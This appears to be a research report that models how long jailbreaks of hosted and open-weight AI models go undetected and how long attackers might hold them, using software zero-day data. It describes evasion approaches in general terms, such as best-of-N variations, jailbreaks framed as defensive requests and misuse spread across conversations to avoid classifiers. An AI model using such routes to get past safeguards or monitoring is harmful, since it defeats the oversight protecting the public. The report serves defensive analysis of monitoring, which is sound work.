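The collection does show that techniques transfer between models. The best prompts, most of them probably written for ChatGPT, succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, an open model. So the first harmful use of a technique may be on another company's model, where the developer investigating the technique has no logs to search. This affects how many people may already know the technique when the developer's own model is released, but not how long it went undetected on that model.

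### How much misuse the safeguards notice

Some tests measure what share of prohibited requests or answers the safeguards catch. In 2023, the researchers ran the GPT-3.5 answers through a filter OpenAI offered for harmful text. It flagged about 13% of the answers obtained with the jailbreaks, and 43% of those obtained with the best prompt.

The equivalent figures for 2026 are much higher, at least in heavily protected areas. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes six new test tasks based on scenarios for novel biological threats. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts when expert testers attempted these tasks. If each prompt had an independent 6.5% chance of escaping detection, three in a row would escape about once in 3,600 tries.

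But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because whatever gets one jailbroken request past a classifier will often get the next one past too. The 6.5% that escaped could be scattered misses, or they could come from one tester whose method nearly always succeeds. That tester could go unnoticed for a very long time, even though the overall percentage is the same in both cases.

OpenAI says it worries most about universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each exchange would increase the attacker's effort exponentially. That is true if one refusal forces the attacker to start again. With a 90% chance of success at each exchange, an attacker would get through 50 exchanges without a refusal only about once in 194 attempts. An attacker who can retry a refused request needs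 about 56 requests in total, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of exchanges.

Even with retries, the attacker leaves five or six refused requests, while a universal jailbreak may leave none. The jailbreaks that give the most help are therefore also likely to go unnoticed for longest, and the average time to detection across all jailbreaks would underestimate theirs.

### Misuse cases with both dates

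Hardly any published misuse cases give both the date of the first harmful use and the date the developer noticed it.

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that accounts that pass certain risk thresholds go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and that it may then restrict or ban them. The card doesn't state how long this usually takes or how much earlier the harmful use began. The date of a ban would also be a poor substitute for the date of detection, because a developer may watch an account for some time before banning it.

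The date of a jailbreak's first use can be hard to establish even when the jailbreak gets a lot of attention. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, discusses a White House report on a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to a passage quoted there, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, like those people make to find and fix flaws. If that is right, Anthropic's logs would contain many similar requests from people protecting their own software. A search for the prompt would find all of them, and Anthropic would need other evidence to identify the first harmful one.

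Developers could improve on this by publishing both dates for some cases, without revealing how any jailbreak works. Assuming a constant hazard, ten such cases would put the average for cases of that kind between about 0.6 and 2.1 times the observed average. That range is wide but much narrower than the eightfold gap between the Symantec and RAND averages. The estimate would still miss every jailbreak that the developer never noticed.

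## Which causes of discovery carry over to jailbreaks

Undetected use of a jailbreak can end in three ways. Someone else can find the same jailbreak and report it, the developer can notice someone using it, or a change made for another reason can stop it from working before anyone notices it.

In a simple model made for this report, each cause has a constant yearly rate: *r* for rediscovery and reporting, *d* for detection through use, and *m* for incidental removal. Rates from separate causes add up, so the average life of a jailbreak is 1/(*r* + *d* + *m*), and the share that end without the developer noticing is *m*/(*r* + *d* + *m*). With invented rates of *r* = 1, *d* = 2 and *m* = 1, the total is 4 a year, so the average jailbreak lasts three months and the developer never notices a quarter of jailbreaks.

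The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* names much the same causes but combines them into a single half-life, which would be about two months with these numbers. A half-life alone doesn't show which cause has changed. If the developer starts replacing its models more often and *m* rises from 1 to 5, the average life halves to six weeks. The average is the same for the jailbreaks the developer notices, because with constant rates, when a jailbreak ends doesn't depend on what ends it. The developer's records would show jailbreaks ending twice as fast, even though its monitoring was no better and the share it never noticed had risen from 25% to 62.5%.

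RAND's hazard of 0.145 a year is an estimate of *r* alone. RAND excluded exploits ended by code rewrites from its survival estimate and found no evidence that use had exposed any of the others. Applying the 6.9-year lifetime to jailbreaks therefore assumes that *r* is about the same and that *d* and *m* are close to zero.

### Does cheap discovery make collisions common?

An expert can find a jailbreak in hours, while BUSBY needed weeks to build an exploit. The expert's speed doesn't imply that other people will soon find the same jailbreak.

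If *N* flaws are equally easy to find and other people report *k* different ones in a year, the chance that they report a particular flaw is *k*/*N*. If they report 57 out of 1,000, the chance is 5.7%, which happens to match RAND's yearly collision rate. If discovery becomes so easy that they report 5,000, but there are a million to find, the chance is only 0.5%. Discovery may be easy because *N* is large.

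Easier discovery therefore raises *r* only if searchers converge on the same techniques. They probably do to some extent, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are easy, with a 50% chance each that someone reports them within a year, and that the other 900 are hard, with a 0.8% chance each. Other people would again report about 57, so the average is still 5.7%, although no individual flaw has that chance. At a constant hazard, an easy flaw would wait 17 months on average for its first report and a hard one 124 years, whereas the average rate implies 17 years for every flaw.

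If an attacker searches in the same way as everyone else, about 87% of the flaws it finds will also be easy ones. The chance that other people report a typical find within a year is then 44%, nearly eight times the average for all flaws, only because the search favors easy flaws.

An attacker who searches where nobody else does can expect far fewer collisions. Ablon notes in her slides that each exploit researcher has unique skills and a particular focus, which helps to explain why so many of BUSBY's vulnerabilities stayed secret. In 2026, language models seem to have led people searching for software flaws to the same ones, judging by the rise in duplicate reports. People looking for jailbreaks may converge too if they all start from the same public attacks or use the same models to search.

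Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that could help separate the easy ones from the hard ones. One of its four scores rates discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the top score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Because the score combines difficulty with secrecy, an easy but secret technique could score the same as a hard one. If developers published their duplicate reports by difficulty, nobody would have to rely on an average that fits neither easy nor hard jailbreaks.

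### Finding a jailbreak is not the same as reporting it

Rediscovery ends a jailbreak's undetected use only if the second finder reports it to the developer, or makes it public and the developer notices. If other people find a jailbreak four times a year but report only a quarter of those finds, *r* is 1.

The reporting share is probably lower for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon,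 and received only an automated reply. If nobody at the company read the email, the jailbreak could still be used undetected even though a second party had found and reported it.

Both authors do this kind of testing and want better reporting routes, so they have an interest in the argument, but the exclusions they describe are public policy and anyone can check them. Their account also shows how quickly *r* can change. After the US government intervened over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can submit cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a confidentiality agreement. Its programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still requires one. Anthropic may therefore hear about cyber jailbreaks much sooner than biological ones, even if both are equally hard to find.

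Confidentiality agreements cause a further problem when a technique works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear whether existing bounty programmes allow a finder to tell a second developer. So *r* has to be counted separately for each developer, and a jailbreak that one company blocked months ago may still be unknown to another.

### One prompt or one technique?

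Estimates of *N* and *r* also depend on what counts as one jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. These jailbreaks may share a small number of components, so *N* could be smaller if we count components instead of combinations.

Suppose an attacker combines three of 20 public techniques, which allow 1,140 possible combinations. If other people report ten of these combinations at random, the chance that one is exactly the attacker's is under 1%, but the chance that at least one shares a technique with the attacker's is over 99%. The chance of a collision therefore depends heavily on whether a collision means an exact match or at least one shared technique.

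Which of these matters depends on what the developer can do with a report. If it can block only the reported combination, an attacker using a different one is unaffected. If the report leads it to the technique the two share, it may find and block the attacker's combination too. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, and say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, each report exposes more secret jailbreaks than a count of identical prompts would suggest.

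In software, two reports describe the same flaw if one fix closes both. This test usually gives a definite answer, but it sometimes fails, as it did when Microsoft's repairs left closely related flaws open.

Nothing similar exists for jailbreaks. A developer usually blocks a jailbreak by training a classifier on examples, which moves the learned boundary between allowed and prohibited requests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, points out that no classifier generalises perfectly, so attackers can still exploit the boundary after it moves.

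Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. The one-fix test would absurdly count every innocent request that the new classifier blocks as the same jailbreak as Amazon's.

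For a stricter test, a developer could train a classifier on examples of one reported jailbreak and check whether it also blocks another, without blocking more innocent requests. This would be a reasonable way to recognise duplicates, but the result would depend on the classifier. With a better classifier, more jailbreaks would count as the same, so the measured collision rate could rise even if attackers and reporters behaved as before.

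The choice of unit affects the other rates too. Counting prompts makes *r* look low, because two people rarely write the same text. It also makes *m* look high, because a small change to the safeguards can stop one wording while another still works. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get through. A single evening of this could produce dozens of very short-lived jailbreaks if we count prompts, but only one jailbreak, which may last for years, if we count techniques.

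### What a developer can see in its traffic

The largest difference between software flaws and jailbreaks is in *d*. Software usually runs on other people's computers, so its vendor rarely sees an attack. A hosted model's developer receives every request, including the attacker's first, and can check conversations again later. Anthropic said in 2025 that it uses classifiers to block requests as they arrive and more powerful ones afterwards to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. The developer can therefore still detect a prompt after it gets past the safeguards.

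The more someone uses a jailbreak, the sooner this is likely to happen. If each jailbroken conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the developer to the technique, *d* is 2 for an attacker who has 2,000 such conversations a year and 0.05 for one who has 50. With *r* and *m* both at 1, the heavy user's jailbreak lasts three months on average and the light user's lasts almost six. Without the other two causes, the light user's jailbreak would last 20 years on average.

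The volume of traffic makes detection harder. Suppose a developer handles ten million conversations a day, 20 of them use an unknown jailbreak, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 18 real cases a day along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 560 flagged conversations to find each real case, and they might not recognise it as a jailbreak.

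Misuse can also look like ordinary work. Anthropic's description of its cyber safeguards includes a category of risky activities that security professionals routinely carry out, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. It says that only context, such as who is doing the work and who authorised it, separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. A developer usually can't verify that context from the conversation.

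Sometimes the pattern appears only across several conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy gave an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time would be unlikely to flag them.

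The developer can connect them only if it has kept the conversations, and often it doesn't keep them for long. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when customers use its models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep API conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days. If its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years.

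Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule in June 2026 for customers whose data it had not previously retained. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N attacks, espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. Customers objected to the rule, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that by September the company was moving to a system that would eventually give enterprises the privacy of zero retention. OpenAI is introducing a similar system, in which automated checks run across related conversations and send the company a narrow warning signal without the text.

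These systems may preserve much of *d*, but they make it harder to measure. An investigator who has an alert without the text has very little to look for in older conversations, even if the customer still has a copy.

A 30-day log also distorts the measured lifetimes. In the invented example, undetected use lasts three months on average. If the chance of detection is the same every day, the developer would notice about 72% of cases more than 30 days after the first use, when the log no longer contains it. If the developer treated the earliest surviving conversation as the first use, it would calculate an average of about 26 days instead of 91. Keeping flagged conversations for longer helps only if the classifiers flagged the early uses, and they tend to miss successful jailbreaks.

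The Fable 5 jailbreak helps show how much a developer's view of its traffic aids discovery. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of Amazon's report. If Anthropic knew of the jailbreak by then, undetected use on that model lasted at most three days. But outside researchers reported the jailbreak, and Anthropic's account mentions no earlier warning from its own monitoring. That is unsurprising if, as reported, the prompts resembled ordinary defensive requests.

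Three days is also atypical, because a famous new model attracts far more testers than one that has been out for a year. The case is evidence of a high *r* just after a major launch, but not of a high *d*.

### Model retirement

Hosted models have much shorter lives than software, which can stay in use for decades with its old flaws still in it. The dates below come from the retirement schedules in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and each model's lifetime starts from the date in its version name.

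| Model | Version | Retirement date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |

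The median time from release to retirement is 14 months across the 11 Claude versions from 2024 and 2025 that have a retirement date. If a jailbreak works on only one model with that lifetime, and someone finds it at a random point before the model retires, it will stop working after seven months on average, even if nobody else detects it.

To last longer, a technique must also work on later models. If each model is available for 14 months, a technique would have to work on six in a row to last seven years. With an 80% chance of working on each new model, it would survive all five changes about a third of the time. With a 50% chance, it would do so 3% of the time.

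An attacker who stays with each model until it is retired and then moves to the newest has to change models about 0.86 times a year, so *m* is 0.86 multiplied by the chance that the technique fails on the new model. For a jailbreak to last 6.9 years on average, *m* would have to be as low as 0.145, which means the technique would have to work on 83% of new models, even if nobody ever reported the jailbreak and the developer never noticed anyone using it.

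No jailbreak of a hosted chatbot has existed long enough to test this, since ChatGPT was less than four years old in October 2026. There is some evidence that techniques carry over. Many prompts in the 2023 collection worked on several companies' models, and *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* notes that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. But people notice when a well-known technique still works and rarely record when one stops working, so these examples probably overstate how often techniques survive.

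Retiring a model does not always end access to it. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point. If it does, jailbreaks for those models could work again, unless newer classifiers block them.

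A model's safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocked more innocent debugging requests than the previous one, so it may well have blocked other jailbreaks disguised as debugging. If so, those jailbreaks stopped working within a month of the model's release, and Anthropic has no record that they existed. Safeguard changes may therefore incidentally remove jailbreaks well before a model is retired, particularly jailbreaks that depend on exact wording.

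### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this applies to hosted models. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer of an open-weight model receives no requests from these copies, so *d* is zero, and can't replace them, so *m* is zero too. The developer can still learn about a jailbreak from a report, but can't fix the copies people already have.

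A jailbreak of an open-weight model can be widely known and still work on every existing copy. RAND's nearest equivalent is the immortal flaw, found in software that its vendor no longer maintains, but there was no public record of the immortal flaws RAND studied.

Attackers may not need a jailbreak. Davies says AISI has seen much less progress in protecting models when attackers can change the weights directly, because they can remove the guardrails. According to the published summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Seven years may be too short an estimate for these models, since a copy keeps working for as long as someone has it.

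Downloaded copies of models shouldn't go into the same average as hosted models. If even 5% of the jailbreaks in a sample never end, the mean has no finite value, although the median is still usable. The danger from an old copy can still fade, even though the copy doesn't change. Anthropic's severity scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools that attackers already have. In one example, a model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This is rated severe if nothing else can find the flaw, but zero today because every scanner can.

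### How sharing changes the rates

Each person who knows a jailbreak can reveal it. If each has a 5% chance per year of doing so, the jailbreak stays secret for an average of 20 years when one person knows it, one year when 20 people do, and about a week when 1,000 do. The real chance varies a lot between people, but the number of people who know a jailbreak can easily matter more than how hard it was to find.

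Sharing also increases *d*, because when more people use a technique, the developer has more conversations in which to notice it. A post on a public forum can end undetected use within hours if the developer's staff read the forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks would rather publish them on X than sign a permanent confidentiality agreement. Publishing is bad for safety in the days before a fix, but it keeps the period of undetected use short.

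People who stand to gain the most from a jailbreak have good reasons not to share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market unless legitimate channels pay well. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, or using them sparingly, until more capable models arrive. The post offers no direct evidence of this, but successful stockpiling would not produce any.

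Sharing within a closed group falls somewhere in between. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such a group has stronger reasons for secrecy than a forum does, but every trainee who uses the technique adds to the traffic that could expose it. Any trainee may also talk later, as some former members evidently have, at least about how they intended to use the AI's help.

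### The case for using RAND's figures

RAND's data are most relevant to a universal jailbreak that took specialists months to develop and that a few disciplined people hold and rarely use. Such a jailbreak would score zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. Its holders would have the same reasons as BUSBY to keep quiet, and because it works on nearly every request, they would trigger few refusals for the developer to notice. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as safeguards improve, so this kind of jailbreak may become more common among serious attackers.

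Anthropic says in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are harder to discover, *r* for a well-hidden one could be even lower than BUSBY's. But Anthropic gives no evidence for the claim, and the difficulty of patching matters only after the developer has noticed the jailbreak.

So RAND's 0.145 a year is a reasonable estimate of *r* for such a jailbreak. But that doesn't justify using the seven-year lifetime as well, because jailbreaks can also end in other ways. The table keeps *r* at 0.145 and assumes the model changes every 14 months. It compares a developer whose monitoring never notices the jailbreak with one whose monitoring would take two years on average to notice it.

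| Chance that the technique works on each new model | Average life if monitoring never notices (*d* = 0) | Average life with weak monitoring (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 80% | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

Only a technique that works on every new model and that monitoring never notices lasts as long as BUSBY's exploits. The other combinations average between about one and three years, which is still long enough to be alarming. Many of the jailbreaks would stop working without anyone noticing them, including three quarters of them if use never led to detection and the chance of transfer to a new model were 50%.

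### The case against

Most jailbreaks probably have little in common with BUSBY's exploits. A typical shared prompt is free, hundreds of people may have it, and none of them loses much if it stops working. The developer can find it on public forums or in its own traffic. If someone would report such a prompt after a month on average, and monitoring would catch it after two weeks on average, it goes undetected for about ten days, while RAND's average for zero-days is about 260 times as long.

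Duplicate reports are a better software comparison here because they come from many people searching popular products with similar tools, but they measure only *r*. The argument also assumes that the developer reads the forums, answers its email and monitors its traffic. If a developer does none of these, even a common prompt could go unnoticed for a long time.

Rare, well-hidden jailbreaks can still make up most of those in use at any moment. Suppose that 30 common jailbreaks appear each month and go unnoticed for ten days, while one secret jailbreak appears each month and goes unnoticed for 20 months. On an average day, about ten common jailbreaks and 20 secret ones would be in use without the developer's knowledge, but the developer's records would contain almost only common ones.

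## What follows from choosing one software figure over another

RAND's median private lifetime of about five years is more than seven times the eight-month median that Bilge and Dumitras found for attacks in Symantec's logs. The choice between them changes estimates of how long a sensible attacker would save a jailbreak and how far back a developer should search after finding one.

### How long to save a jailbreak

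*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay on the Substack newsletter dlscience, looks at this from the attacker's side. Its author, who thanks Davies of AISI for discussions, defines a jailbreak broadly enough to include scaffolds, programs that split a harmful task among several AI agents.

In the essay's model, an attacker has a strong jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. A jailbreak with a half-life of *h* months still works after a wait of *D* months with probability 2^(−*D*/*h*). Model capability doubles every *t* months, and each doubling adds the same amount of value. A jailbreak that would bring in $100 of illicit profit today would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The essay takes *t* as 4.3 months, from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. The expected value of waiting, relative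 to immediate use, is

*U*(*D*) = 2^(−*D*/*h*) × (1 + *D*/*t*)

Each extra month of waiting adds 1/*t* to the value of a working jailbreak, but also brings a chance of about (ln 2)/*h* of losing everything it is worth by then, which is 1 + *D*/*t*. The best time to stop waiting is when the gain equals the expected loss:

1/*t* = (ln 2/*h*) × (1 + *D*/*t*), so *D* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

With a constant hazard, a jailbreak with half-life *h* has an average life of *h*/ln 2, so the rule is for the attacker to wait for the average life minus one doubling time. If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

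| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months (RAND's median) | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 times |
| 8 months (the Symantec median) | 7 months | 53% | 1.4 times |
| 1 month (invented, for a jailbreak many people could find) | 0 | 100% | The same |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than *t* × ln 2, or about three months. The essay cites RAND's median in a footnote about the half-life, but doesn't claim that it applies to jailbreaks. The essay concludes that an attacker might hold a jailbreak for "months or years", and the table shows how much the results vary across that range.

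The wait needn't be exactly 82 months, because any wait from about four to ten years gives an expected value within roughly 10% of the best. The doubling time affects the waits much less than the half-life does. If capabilities doubled every three months, the two positive waits would lengthen by only 1.3 months.

### Used and unused exploits have different lifetimes

The essay had a forerunner in Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), which is about when states should use their zero-day exploits. It gives each exploit two survival probabilities. Persistence is the chance that an exploit still works a year later if its owner leaves it unused, and stealth is the chance that it still works if the owner uses it. High persistence favours waiting, while high stealth favours using the exploit now, because the owner can probably use it again.

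RAND's hazard rate is a reasonable estimate for persistence and implies 86.5% a year. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev suggest the 312-day average from Symantec's logs, which implies about 31% a year. The two software figures therefore measure different things. Strictly speaking, the eight-month half-life doesn't belong in the essay's formula, because it comes from exploits that attackers were already using.

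Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence at close to 100%, because people had independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of serious browser flaws over three years. That estimate is too high. Duplicate reports stop once the vendor fixes a flaw, so the 3 to 5% figure undercounts rediscovery.

The essay says that using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover and patch, but its formula has no separate term for this. The essay assumes that the attacker gets one payoff, at a time the attacker chooses. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an owner whose exploit is as likely to survive when used as when saved should use it at every opportunity, because saving it gains nothing. The same goes for a jailbreak that an attacker can use lightly on today's model and again on next year's.

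Their owner also faces stakes that rise and fall, whereas the stakes for the essay's attacker grow steadily. In their simplest example, the roll of a six-sided die sets the stakes each year, and a gain a year from now is worth 10% less than one today. With the two software figures above, the best policy is to act whenever the stakes are 3 or more, which happens in two years out of three. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for 16 or 32, which come up in one year out of three. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal who exploits stolen card details, there is no reason to wait.

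Discounting later payoffs by the same 10% a year also shortens the wait in the essay's model, from 82 months to 45.

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin offer an alternative model that they say has fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Measurement is an even bigger problem for jailbreaks, for which there seem to be no published estimates of persistence or stealth.

### Do attackers hold jailbreaks back?

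The essay's main conclusion is that developers may be overestimating their safeguards, because they see only the attacks people are willing to reveal. This conclusion depends on attackers being strategic, and observed jailbreaks show little sign of this. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations, even in specialised jailbreaking communities, and that their complexity was stable over time. The paper interprets this as a sign of natural limits on how sophisticated jailbreaks can get.

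That inference is weak because jailbreaks held in reserve wouldn't show up in the conversations. The result is better evidence about ordinary jailbreakers, who seem to use whatever jailbreaks they have.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) can't settle the question either. Its chart of popular jailbreaks replacing one another is based on a synthetic sample, so it isn't evidence that people used each new one as it appeared. The researchers assumed that people will use any jailbreak that works, and drew jailbreaks for each day in proportion to their votes on a website called Jailbreak Chat.

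A major release is a better test, since a strategic attacker would stop waiting then and use any saved jailbreaks. Wilson (2026), in *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks*, reports that people had bypassed at least some of Claude Fable 5's restrictions within about a week of its launch. Attackers with saved jailbreaks could have done this, but so could people who started from nothing on release day, since AISI's experts typically need only hours. A developer could learn a little more by trying each new jailbreak on its older models. If a jailbreak fails on all of them, probably no one had been saving it.

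The short search times also weaken the case for saving jailbreaks at all. The essay's attacker has one jailbreak and cannot replace it, but someone who can find another in seven hours has little reason to save the first for seven years. Saving makes more sense for attacks that are hard to replace, such as a scaffold that took months of specialist work.

The essay also argues that many groups with strong cybersecurity skills may not be attacking AI models yet, because the models are still too weak to be useful to them. If these groups start when the models improve, today's attacks will be a poor guide to later ones, even if nobody is stockpiling attacks. This seems the more robust of the essay's two arguments, because it doesn't depend on attacks staying secret for years.

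### Surviving new models and gaining value

A jailbreak saved for a better model has to work on that model. The essay's half-life is supposed to include failure to transfer, but RAND's median covers only discovery by outsiders. Suppose again that the developer changes its model every 14 months. With RAND's average life of 6.9 years, the best wait is about 79 months if the technique is certain to work on each new model. The wait drops to 34 months if the chance is 80%, and to 17 if it is 50%. All three waits are long enough to support the essay's general point, but the assumption about transfer matters far more than how precise RAND's figure is.

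The essay also assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack, though it acknowledges that some may not. A jailbreak of those developers' models could keep working long after they discovered it, so the attacker would have less to lose by using it early.

The assumption about value is even less certain. In the essay, value grows by equal steps as capability doubles, though a footnote acknowledges that it could grow faster or slower. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of realistic freelance projects, offers a rough check. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026), the best model completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and Fable 5 completed 16.1% eight months later. That is 6.4 times as many, whereas the essay's formula gives a factor of 2.9 for the same period, and even doubling every 4.3 months would give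 only 3.6.

This is one benchmark of legitimate work, and its very low starting score makes large multiples easy to reach. But if the value of misuse did double along with capability, the calculation would no longer give a sensible waiting time. An attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would do best to wait forever, and one with a shorter half-life would do best to act immediately.

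Value could also stop growing once a model can do everything the attacker needs. If an attacker could gain at most three times today's value, the growth ends after two doublings, or 8.6 months, and even a jailbreak with RAND's half-life isn't worth holding beyond that point. For someone who wants answers to a few specific questions, 8.6 months seems more realistic than 82.

### Adding five cases to a software figure

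A long wait before a jailbreak's first harmful use doesn't lengthen the period of undetected use. A developer might estimate that period by starting from a software figure and correcting it as its own cases come in. The example below is invented, but it uses a standard method for combining old and new evidence.

The developer treats the software figure as one past case, so RAND's average becomes one discovery in 6.9 years of exposure. The developer then notices five jailbreaks that, according to its logs, had been in use for half a year in total, or about 37 days each. The combined record is six discoveries in 7.4 years. If the developer starts from the Symantec average of 312 days (0.85 years) instead, the combined record is six discoveries in 1.35 years.

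| Starting figure | Discoveries | Years of exposure | Hazard per year | Average undetected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 6.9 years | 1 + 5 | 6.9 + 0.5 | 0.81 | 450 days |
| Symantec logs, 312 days | 1 + 5 | 0.85 + 0.5 | 4.4 | 82 days |
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 37 days |

The same five cases lead to estimates that differ by a factor of 12. RAND's figure accounts for only one of the six discoveries but 93% of the exposure, so it keeps the estimated hazard low. If discoveries continued at the same pace, the developer would need 67 cases to bring the estimated average below 73 days, which is twice the average it had observed. It would need seven if it started from 312 days instead of RAND's figure.

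Counting RAND's figure as a single case is a much stronger assumption than it appears. It treats the hazard as unknown, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/6.9 a year. Under that distribution, the probability of a hazard of 10 a year or more, the rate in the five cases, is e^(−69), or effectively zero. With the 312-day figure, it is about one in 5,000. If the developer counted all of RAND's evidence, 63 deaths in about 434 years, the five new cases would barely change the average lifetime, which would be 6.4 years.

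A developer that is unsure which software figure to use can give both starting points equal weight, then compare how well each predicted the new cases. Five discoveries in half a year are about 3,300 times as probable under the 312-day starting point as under RAND's, so the developer could practically drop RAND's figure for jailbreaks like these five.

### The cases that are missing

The five cases are also too few to give a reliable estimate on their own. The true average for jailbreaks of this kind could easily be anywhere from 18 to 112 days. That range assumes the developer's records are complete, but they leave out every jailbreak that is still unnoticed.

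If three other jailbreaks had each been in use for six months without the developer knowing, total exposure would be two years instead of half a year. Five discoveries in two years would imply an average of 146 days, four times the average without the missing cases. The estimate would rise to 174 days when starting from the 312-day figure and to 541 days when starting from RAND's seven-year figure. The evidence would still favour the 312-day figure by more than 100 to one, so the missing cases would have to be far more numerous or much older to make the seven-year figure credible.

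A developer could get a better idea of what it misses by having trusted testers use little-known jailbreaks from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team. The developer would know how long each test had gone unnoticed, so it could include even undetected tests in the calculation, as RAND did with exploits that were still secret. This would measure only detection through use, and the testers would have to behave like real attackers, including patient ones who send very little.

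### How far back to search and how long to keep logs

If the hazard of detection is constant, a log search has to go back 2.3 times the average undetected lifetime to reach the first use of nine in ten jailbreaks. That is 84 days if the average is 37 days, 190 days if it is 82, and almost three years if it is 450. Allowing for uncertainty about the hazard adds 20 to 30% to each period.

The search can go back only as far as the logs do. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks whose first use would still be in the logs when the developer noticed them.

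| Logs kept for | Average of 37 days | Average of 82 days | Average of 450 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 56% | 31% | 6% |
| 90 days | 92% | 66% | 18% |
| One year | Nearly 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Two years | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Keeping conversations for 90 days instead of 30 adds about 35 percentage points under either of the shorter averages and 12 under the longest, so a developer has a good case for 90 days whichever figure is the right starting point. The case for a second year depends almost entirely on that choice, because the extra year adds 24 points under RAND's figure and almost nothing under the others. Keeping every customer's conversations that long is a serious loss of privacy, and it is hard to justify with a figure that five cases were enough to discredit.

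Retention rules that depend on flags are a compromise. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the two-year limit on flagged API conversations also applies to consumer chats, and classifier scores are kept for up to seven years. The same limits apply to commercial products such as Claude for Work. The seven-year limit happens to match RAND's average, but a score without the text shows only that a classifier flagged something. The score could help connect an account to a newly found jailbreak, but it would be weak evidence that the account had used it.

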